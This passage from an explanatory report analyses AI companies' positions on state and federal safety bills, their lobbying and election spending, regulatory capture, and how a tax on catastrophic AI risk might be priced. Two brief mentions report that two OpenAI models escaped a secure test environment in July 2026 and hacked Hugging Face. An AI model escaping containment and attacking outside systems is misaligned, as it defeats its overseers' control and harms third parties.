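But Anthropic had helped make the bill easier to accept. Legislators removed a proposed new regulator and cut back the state's power to act before harm occurred, both of which Anthropic had criticised. According to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, Wiener thought these and other changes had met Anthropic's core concerns. Anthropic still disliked several provisions, including the checks on cloud customers. It wasn't a cloud provider, but two of its investors, Amazon and Google,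 were.

The letter also gives some indication of how Anthropic might view a risk tax. It argued that AI companies are currently better placed than most others to work out which precautions are effective, so “incentivizing the right outcome seems more promising than prescribing rules”. Economists make the same argument for Pigouvian taxes. But Anthropic suggested stronger liability, private regulators or insurance regulation instead of a tax, and it objected to enforcement before harm occurs, which is when a risk tax, unlike liability, would charge a company.

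### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, requires less of large developers. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The bill doesn't require outside audits or create the liability that companies had disliked in SB 1047. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 would turn companies' voluntary commitments into law, “to establish a level playing field”. Suppose one developer spends $100 million a year on safety while its competitor spends nothing. A law that makes both spend $100 million removes the careful developer's disadvantage by raising its rival's costs. Whether the law makes competition fair or is a trick to hurt the rival depends on whether the precautions are worth $100 million a year.

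Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, saying that powerful AI “won't wait for consensus in Washington”. Two technology trade groups, CTA and Chamber of Progress, were lobbying against the bill, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said the bill put start-ups at a disadvantage, though its main duties applied only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million. An investor hoping to own part of the next company of that size would still be expected to object.

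OpenAI tried to reduce what California would require of it. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom, the company's chief global affairs officer suggested that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had committed to testing with a federal agency, so it would have had little more to do. Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers from burdens that larger companies could bear more easily, which a company trying to crush start-ups wouldn't do.

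A year later, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. In July 2026, two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing and to strengthen security.

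Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that these requirements could become a “moat” protecting OpenAI from newer companies, but added that the protections might also be necessary. His warning is more credible because his business could benefit from stricter rules.

OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Since it has already adopted them, it would lose little from a rule that made its competitors do the same. But a company alarmed by what its models had done would ask for the same rule. Unless California also lowered the $500 million threshold, the rule would mainly affect large rivals such as Anthropic, Google and Meta.

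In September 2026, Lehane went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calling for mandatory national safety requirements. He also announced that, until Congress acts, OpenAI would support four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments. In 2024 OpenAI had argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models.

OpenAI's position on liability fits the prediction better. It backed a bill in April 2026 that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Liability for a catastrophe could bankrupt a company, whereas the cost of following safety rules is fairly predictable.

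New York's RAISE Act shows how much the details matter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies.

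Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that made it much more like SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result. Andreessen Horowitz had opposed the bill, and a super PAC it helped fund attacked the bill's sponsor. As predicted, the closed-model developers were more comfortable with a law that made them report risks than with one that could stop a release.

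### Federal preemption and the White House accord

Most AI companies say they want one national law instead of many state laws. This is reasonable, because otherwise they might have to write a different version of the same report for each state. But a company that wants consistent regulation and a company that wants none can both ask for preemption, in which Congress overrides state law.

Suppose three state laws each cost a developer $20 million a year, and one national law would cost $30 million. Replacing the state laws with the national one would save the developer $30 million a year. Overriding the state laws without a replacement would save it $60 million. A company that really wants national regulation would oppose the second option even though it is cheaper.

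Congress considered something close to that option in 2025. The House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, without setting national safety standards. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported a ban of this kind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed it in a newspaper article, calling it too blunt, and argued for a national transparency standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

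Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also warned in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. Nvidia sells chips and would have had few direct duties under laws such as SB 53, so the table predicts less hostility than he showed. He may have thought that anything that slowed his customers would reduce Nvidia's sales.

The companies found it easier to agree on voluntary measures. President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

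Meta and OpenAI had both opposed SB 1047, which also required outside audits. They may have changed their minds about audits as models became more dangerous. But the accord doesn't expose them to the lawsuits that SB 1047 would have allowed, and a company can leave a voluntary agreement if it becomes expensive. Signing also pleased a president who could help or hurt their businesses. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of which binding laws they would accept.

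### The dispute over Anthropic's motives

Anthropic has supported more safety laws than its main competitors. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused it in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues more generally that large technology companies tend to protect their own position by shaping the laws meant to restrain them.

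Anthropic's letters give this theory some support. The company told Newsom that SB 1047 would be a “feasible compliance burden for companies like ours”, and the laws it has backed mostly require things it already does. It also sells its models partly on their reputation for safety, so it benefits when a law makes every company publish its precautions, because customers can then compare them.

However, a company would struggle to capture the market from start-ups with laws that exempt them. Amodei made this point in his reply to Sacks, and added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) also lists the exemption for smaller companies as one of the law's merits. SB 53 does cover competitors such as Google and Meta, which can afford lawyers more easily than Anthropic can.

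The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, made a different accusation on 18 November 2026, in a statement it organised that called Anthropic “not a safe AI company” because the company warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. In issue 86 of its newsletter, the Center reported that the statement had gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

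The Center probably doesn't oppose Anthropic out of dislike for regulation, since its political arm sponsored SB 1047. Its accusation could also be true even if Anthropic sincerely wants safety laws, because a company could be taking unacceptable risks and still want the government to make every company, including itself, take fewer.

Anthropic cites its mission as the reason it both builds AI and lobbies on regulation. It says that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so safety-focused developers should be among the leaders, where they can study the most capable models and influence the rules. In its 2024 letter, it hoped that transparency would promote a "race to the top". This explanation is coherent but very convenient for the company, because it justifies building almost any model that a competitor might otherwise build first.

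In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safeguards weren't good enough. It argued that a careful company that stops alone may let less careful ones set the pace of development. If a pause cost Anthropic, say, $10 billion in sales and its competitors took nearly all of that business, the public would gain little safety. A law that made every developer pause would let Anthropic keep most of its customers and make the public safer.

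A company could therefore give up the promise and still support binding laws whether it cared about its mission or only about money, so the change is little evidence of whether Anthropic's support for regulation is sincere. It is better evidence about the value of voluntary promises, because Anthropic made this one knowing it had competitors and abandoned it when keeping it might have become very expensive.

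Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public gives it another reason to protect its profits. An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a new law reduced the company's value by 5%, and a listing makes such losses visible every day. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may legally weigh its mission against profit, but many new shareholders will want it to choose profit. Anthropic supported SB 1047 and SB 53 before it filed its plans to list, so the listing can't explain that support.

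The filing also supports part of the critics' case. In an amended version on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, a judgment based mainly on what it expected of future models. So it expects to speed up the kind of development it warns about.

The capture theory explains the details of Anthropic's positions better than it explains why the company supports regulation at all. A company interested only in profit could have joined its competitors in opposing SB 1047, or kept quiet about preemption. Most likely, Anthropic's leaders believe regulation is necessary and also prefer laws their company can afford.

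### What financial interest doesn't explain

Some founders formed their views before they had a company to protect. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules*, even though the bill could have covered the very large models his company xAI was training. He was also suing OpenAI at the time and might have hoped the bill would hurt it more than xAI. But he had been calling for AI regulation for years before he founded xAI, so belief explains his support at least as well.

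Employees can disagree with their company too. Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter* reports that staff at those three companies supported SB 1047. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reports that two former OpenAI researchers wrote a letter criticising the company's opposition to the bill. None of the three companies changed sides before the veto. Staff pressure may matter more at a company such as Anthropic, which has recruited many people for their concern about AI and would struggle to replace them.

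Reputation can also lead a company to accept a rule that costs it money. OpenAI had an obvious reason to look responsible after its models attacked Hugging Face, and supporting stricter monitoring was one way to do so. This is still a kind of self-interest, but it is difficult to use for predictions, because any position a company takes can be explained afterward as an attempt either to look good or to save money.

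The benefit of preventing a worse law is easier to calculate. Suppose a developer sees a 30% chance of a harsh law that would cost it $500 million, and believes that a mild law costing $20 million would reduce that chance to 10%. The mild law would cut the expected cost of the harsh one by $100 million, leaving the developer $80 million better off. Anthropic had a slightly different worry in 2024, that “burdensome or illogical rules” would discredit the whole effort to prevent AI catastrophes. That worry could lead even a company that wanted strict laws later to prefer mild ones first.

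## How do AI companies spend money on politics, and does it change the rules?

AI companies and their leaders pay for lobbyists, election adverts, trade associations and research. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, they gave political groups more than $180 million, but many of the candidates those groups backed in close races lost. Research on other industries suggests that political money helps companies get meetings, and that even a small effect on a law can repay what they spend.

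### Why small groups organise better

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones in politics. When a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who didn't help pay for it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation is stronger in a large group, where each person's share of the benefit is tiny.

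The US peanut programme, for example, cost each consumer $1.23 a year and brought each farmer about $11,100. According to Keohane and colleagues, its quotas, import restrictions and price supports moved $255 million a year from consumers to farmers and wasted another $34 million. A consumer who gave $10 to a campaign against the programme would have needed about eight years to recover the money, even if the campaign won. A farmer who gave $500 to defend it would have been protecting more than twenty times that amount every year. If all of the roughly 23,000 farmers had given $500, they would have raised $11.5 million.

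Even 23,000 farmers can have trouble getting everyone to contribute to a political campaign, but AI developers have much less trouble because there are so few of them. Suppose a risk tax would cost four developers $250 million a year each. Any one of them would gain by paying for a successful $20 million campaign against it alone. The same tax would raise only about $3 a year for each American, and some of the people it would protect haven't been born.

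George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things they can't, such as keep out their competitors. Keohane and colleagues compare his model to an auction, because the governing party supports whichever group offers the most. They object that the model leaves out pressure from voters and differences between legislators.

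Stigler's work helped make regulatory capture a common explanation for bad rules. Capture is the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that people diagnose it too easily. They say an accuser should show what policy would have served the public, that the actual policy moved away from it towards the industry, and that the industry's own efforts caused the move. Evidence that a company lobbied and then got a law it liked meets only part of that test.

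### Federal lobbying

US companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. These are the amounts for five of them in the first half of 2026, in millions of dollars:

| Company | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), which also reports that Anthropic spent $360,000 in the same quarter of 2025. By the end of June, Anthropic had spent more than $3.5 million, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025 (Quartz, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia spent $1.25 million in the second quarter and Oracle, which rents out computing power, spent almost $2 million.

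*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying from July to September, the most of any large technology company. That brought its total for the first nine months of the year to about $19 million. Meta also lobbies about social media, so this total overstates its spending on AI lobbying.

Sources disagree about how much OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent together in the third quarter. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter, while the Albanian news site 24 Orë gives almost $6 million. The Project's figures imply a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the amounts above add up to only $4.4 million. The Project may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report to the companies' own totals, which usually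 already include them.

The companies' own spending is only part of the total. Issue One's *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026) puts first-quarter lobbying spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million. Washington's lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) reported that six of the companies employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

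Companies have to list the subjects they lobby on, but not how much they spend on each, so their reports don't show how much they spent trying to influence taxes. Anthropic's subjects in the second quarter included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Google and Microsoft listed taxes as well as trade and export controls.

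### Who pays for election campaigns

*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), from the Campaign Legal Center, counts more than $180 million in political gifts from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from individuals such as Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The Center wants stricter limits on political money. Some of the money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The rest went to groups that don't disclose their donors.

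Much of that money did not go to congressional races. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Two networks with opposite aims, Leading the Future and Public First, dominated the spending.

Andreessen and Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI president Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and one national AI law that overrides state laws. Its supporters argue that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

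Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to a non-profit in the same network on condition that the money didn't go towards elections. The New York Post put Anthropic's total at $40 million in two gifts (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*).

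A condition like Anthropic's may not prevent the donation from increasing election spending. Suppose a network plans to spend $20 million on public education and $20 million on elections, and a donor gives it $20 million for education only. The network can then move its own education money to elections, doubling its election budget.

Smaller groups support regulation too. They include Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, and You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Separately, Meta announced in 2025 that it would fund its own super PACs in state elections.

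### How their candidates fared

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

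Leading the Future punished Bores, a legislator who had regulated its donors, but the winner may vote much as he would have. The campaign could still have been worthwhile for the donors if it made other legislators afraid to write similar bills, though nobody can count how many bills it deterred.

Both networks then became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but Sledge found in late October that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him the companies had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

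These are some of the contested races in November:

| Race | Candidate | Help from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million from Leading the Future and an ally | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 from Leading the Future | Won |
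| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 from Public First | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,000 from Public First | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | $600,000 from Public First, against his opponent | Won |

The losses don't prove that the money was useless or harmful. Democrats did well across the country, so Republicans in close races were likely to lose with or without help from AI companies, and the money might have made some of those losses smaller.

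Some evidence suggests that the money became a liability. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina, Democrats ran an advert attacking Laurie Buckhout for her support from an AI super PAC, and Buckhout also lost. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in which campaign adverts promised to hold technology companies accountable. Tech Oversight campaigns for tougher rules and published its count before the results, so it had a reason to make the message look powerful. But Altman also said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

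A group's overall win rate is a poor measure of its influence. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, was the model for Leading the Future and claimed to have backed the winner in about 92% of its races in 2026. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

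Spending on a candidate who is sure to win can still be useful to donors, who will want to talk to that politician after the election. Neither AI network campaigned mainly on taxes, but their spending shows that AI companies and investors will pay a lot to influence safety rules. A risk tax could give them more reason to spend.

### Trade associations, think tanks and hiring

A trade association can oppose a law that its members don't want to oppose publicly. OpenAI and Apple are partners of Chamber of Progress, according to Bloomberg Government. The association lobbied against California's SB 53, while OpenAI itself asked for an easier way to comply. Chamber of Progress says its partners have no vote or veto over its positions, but a company that disagrees with an association it funds can still say so publicly or leave.

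Companies can also support arguments they like by funding think tanks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which published *The Case Against Taxing Robots* in 2019, lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its supporters. Google has listed the Cato Institute, whose analyst criticised the Sanders plan, among the groups it funds. The Tax Foundation, which published Muresianu's critique of AI taxes, takes donations from companies, foundations and individuals.

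Companies may give to groups that already agree with them, so these donations don't show that anyone paid for a conclusion. Cato and the Tax Foundation opposed most new taxes long before generative AI existed. Brookings has also received money from Google, Meta and Microsoft, yet it published Korinek and Lockwood's article on how to tax AI. Donations probably have more effect on how much each group can publish than on what a particular economist believes.

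People who worry about AI risk fund policy work too. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding an organisation that paid the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices. The foundation's main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, so the advisers' work could have affected the value of his investment, even if he cared only about safety.

Companies also pay for academic research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) found that, among AI professors at four leading universities who disclosed their funding, more than half had received money from large technology companies. Much of this money pays for ordinary technical work, but a professor who hopes for another grant from a company may hesitate to recommend taxing it.

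Hiring from government gives a company both knowledge and contacts. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army Secretary, two months after he left the Pentagon. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied whether lobbyists' clients pay for knowledge or contacts. They found that the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a US senator fell by 24% when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients must have been paying partly for their access to the senator.

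### What experts said about capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, gave an early account of how capture might work in AI. They interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy and asked which companies were influencing the rules, how they did it and what a captured policy would look like. They then counted how many interviewees brought up each channel of influence:

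| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture (influencing research and researchers) | 10 |
| Information management (controlling what officials learn) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status (officials deferring to prestigious people) | 7 |
| Media capture (influencing news coverage) | 7 |

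The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals and neglected others. More of them mentioned agenda-setting than lobbying, although agenda-setting doesn't appear in any spending report. For example, an executive might need only a few meetings to persuade officials to spend a year discussing competition with China instead of a risk tax.

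The counts are a rough guide because they come from only 17 interviews. They show what experts had noticed or suspected, not whether the companies succeeded, and experts might miss a channel that worked very well. The interviews also took place before Leading the Future and Public First existed, so election spending might rank higher in a new survey.

### Access to officials

Researchers have tested few questions about political money with experiments, but they have tested whether donors get better access. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told a randomly chosen set of offices that the attendees would be donors and told the rest only that they would be local constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely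 to attend when they expected donors.

Because the offices that heard about the donations were chosen at random, the difference is hard to explain any other way. But getting a meeting doesn't show that the donors changed how anyone voted. They may have changed nobody's mind, or the official may have already agreed with them.

### One bill's amendments

California's SB 1047 changed considerably before Governor Newsom vetoed it. The July 2024 version would have created a state body to oversee the most powerful models and made it a crime for developers to lie to it about safety. It would also have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models wouldn't cause a catastrophe, and allowed the attorney general to seek penalties before anyone was harmed.

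By the end of August, legislators had dropped the new body, limited the state's power to act before harm occurred, and replaced the criminal penalties with civil ones. Developers now had to take only "reasonable care".

Reasonable care is the standard in negligence law, so this last change moved the bill further from a risk tax, which would charge even careful developers for the risk that remains.

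Anthropic had asked for several of these changes in a public letter in July, so it clearly had some influence. It is much less clear whether this was regulatory capture. Legislators may have found its arguments convincing, or needed the changes to win votes from colleagues who had never read the letter. The weaker bill may also have been better for the public if a stronger one could not have passed.

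Newsom then vetoed the bill, saying that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. Companies, investors and several Democratic members of Congress had urged him to veto it, and California's economy depends heavily on the technology industry. He could have made the same decision without any lobbying, so the veto alone can't show how much effect the lobbying had.

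### Lobbying and lower taxes

Several studies have found that companies that lobby more pay less tax. *Lobbying and Taxes* (Brian Richter, Krislert Samphantharak and Jeffrey Timmons, 2009) compared US companies' lobbying spending in one year with their effective tax rates in the next. It estimated that a 1% increase in lobbying spending lowered the tax rate of the average company that lobbied by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

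The direction of this result is more believable than its size, because an effect that large can't hold for big changes in spending. Even at the low end, a company that doubled its lobbying would cut its tax rate by about 35 percentage points, which was the entire federal corporate rate at the time.

Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, studied a single tax break. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of about 5% instead of the usual 35%. Companies that had lobbied for the break saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying.

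The $220 is the return on lobbying only if Congress would have refused the tax break without the lobbying. Hundreds of companies used the break, including many that hadn't lobbied for it. Congress might have passed it anyway because legislators expected the money to create jobs, in which case the lobbying earned nothing.

The first study has a similar problem, because something else could cause both the lobbying and the lower tax. Suppose an AI company plans to build $10 billion of data centres next year. It hires lobbyists this year to help with permits and electricity, and next year it deducts the equipment's cost from its taxable income. Its tax rate falls soon after its lobbying rises, even if the lobbyists achieved nothing. Large companies are also more likely than small ones to have both lobbyists and good tax lawyers.

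Correlations can also understate the effect of lobbying. Companies spend most when they face a serious threat, so heavy lobbying often comes just before a law they dislike. If $50 million of lobbying cut the chance of a harsh law from 90% to 60%, the law would probably still pass, and the lobbying would appear to have had no effect.

### Small effects and large stakes

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington for several years and found that the side with more money won only slightly more often. On most issues, policy did not change. This pattern favors a company fighting a new risk tax, because the company wins if policy stays the same.

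Karam Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, found that lobbying had a very small effect on whether energy proposals became law. She still estimated an average return of over 130%, because the proposals were worth so much to the companies. Similarly, if an AI developer faced a risk tax of $1 billion a year, and $10 million of lobbying cut the chance of the tax by two percentage points, the lobbying would save the developer an expected $20 million in the first year alone.

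The closest precedent for a risk tax in this research is the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which would have made US companies hold permits for their greenhouse gas emissions. It passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but never reached a vote in the Senate. *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, 2019) uses share prices to estimate how much each company would gain or lose from the bill, and compares this with the company's lobbying. It concludes that lobbying by both sides combined lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%, and that companies expecting losses lobbied more effectively than those expecting gains.

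The estimate depends on a model of how lobbying works, so the exact figures are uncertain. The bill could also have failed for other reasons, since its estimated chance of success without any lobbying was 55%.

If political money worked very reliably, AI companies would probably spend far more. The Campaign Legal Center reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion. The $180 million from the whole group of donors is less than 0.01% of the two companies' combined value. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder (2003) reviewed dozens of studies of donations and votes in Congress. About three-quarters of the results showed no significant effect or one in the wrong direction. They concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics. That explanation fits someone who gives $50 better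 than an investor who gives $25 million.

### When industries spend heavily and lose

Sherrod Brown lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024 after Fairshake spent about $40 million against him, and Fairshake took credit for the result. Congress then passed a law on digital currencies that the cryptocurrency industry wanted, with votes from many Democrats. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. It was the industry's most expensive defeat that year. White argues that much of Fairshake's power came from legislators' fear of it. If so, campaign spending can help an industry get the laws it wants for a while, even if it never changes an election result.

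AI companies had a similar defeat in 2025, when the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on most state AI regulation. Supporters had tried to save the ban by tying it to federal broadband money, then by offering to shorten it to five years and exempt some child-protection laws. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to losing their states' powers. But in December President Trump gave the companies part of what Congress had refused them by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

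Tobacco companies have fought taxes on their harmful product, and they have not always won. In a March 2012 poll, two-thirds of California voters supported a ballot proposal to raise the cigarette tax by $1 a pack. But tobacco companies spent about $47 million against it, roughly four times what its supporters spent, and it lost in June by less than one percentage point. In 2016 the companies spent about $71 million against an increase of $2 a pack, and 64% of voters approved it.

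The supporters were much better organised the second time. They raised about $35 million, half as much as the tobacco companies, much of it from doctors' and hospitals' groups whose members would receive some of the revenue through the state's health programme. The 2016 vote also coincided with a presidential election, when turnout is higher, so money can't explain the whole difference. But the companies spent more than before to stop a tax twice as large, and lost by a wide margin.

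## Are the objections to a risk tax sound?

A company that would lose $1 billion a year to a risk tax has a financial motive to say that nobody can measure AI risk. That motive is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Some of the best objections to the tax come from people with no obvious stake in an AI company, such as academic economists.

The objections are strongest against taxes on computing power and against the hope that a tax alone could prevent an irreversible catastrophe. They are weaker against a charge for harms that experts can estimate, such as an increased chance of an epidemic.

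### Pricing a catastrophe

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a tax rate, so critics conclude that any rate would be arbitrary.

The arithmetic itself is easy. The reader who priced Nate Soares's "apocalypse insurance" multiplied a 0.38% chance of extinction by twenty years of world output, roughly $2,000 trillion, and split the result into 77 yearly payments:

0.0038 × $2,000 trillion ÷ 77 = about $99 billion a year

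The 0.38% estimate came from superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, in a 2022 tournament. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, says 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Their estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, according to a comment on the forum post *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*.

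Other groups are just as divided. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave a median chance of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. In 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI examined their disagreement for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried group at 20%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

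Here is the same calculation with each of these probabilities:

| Whose estimate | Probability | Industry's bill per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, 5th percentile | About 1 in a million | $25 million |
| Sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% | $31 billion |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | $99 billion |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | $1.3 trillion |
| AI researchers, mean | 16.2% | $4.2 trillion |
| Worried group, 2023 | 20% | $5.2 trillion |
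| Amodei | 10–25% | $2.6–6.5 trillion |
| 2022 tournament, 95th percentile | 37% | $9.6 trillion |

These people weren't all answering the same question, since the researchers' question had no deadline and Amodei's wording covers disasters that humanity would survive. Even so, the lowest bill would be trivial for a large AI company, while the highest is almost a tenth of everything the world produces.

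Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models, and the median answer was 10%. Kauk thinks the answers probably repeated what people had already published, so they don't settle the matter.

The size of the harm is uncertain too. Twenty years of world output comes to about $250,000 for each person alive. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person, which implies $10 million per life. Using that value for everyone would multiply every bill in the table by 40.

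Despite this disagreement, officials would need a more exact estimate of the risk only if it were below about 1%. A tax bill of more than $1 trillion a year, roughly the whole value of OpenAI or Anthropic, would stop the industry whether the true probability was 5% or 37%. Even below 1%, a low estimate doesn't justify a low tax. In the economic model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), society would give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid a 1% risk.

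A government that refuses to tax the harm still sets a price on it, which is zero. A rule that requires $1 billion of safeguards but not $2 billion also depends on somebody's guess about how much the extra safety is worth.

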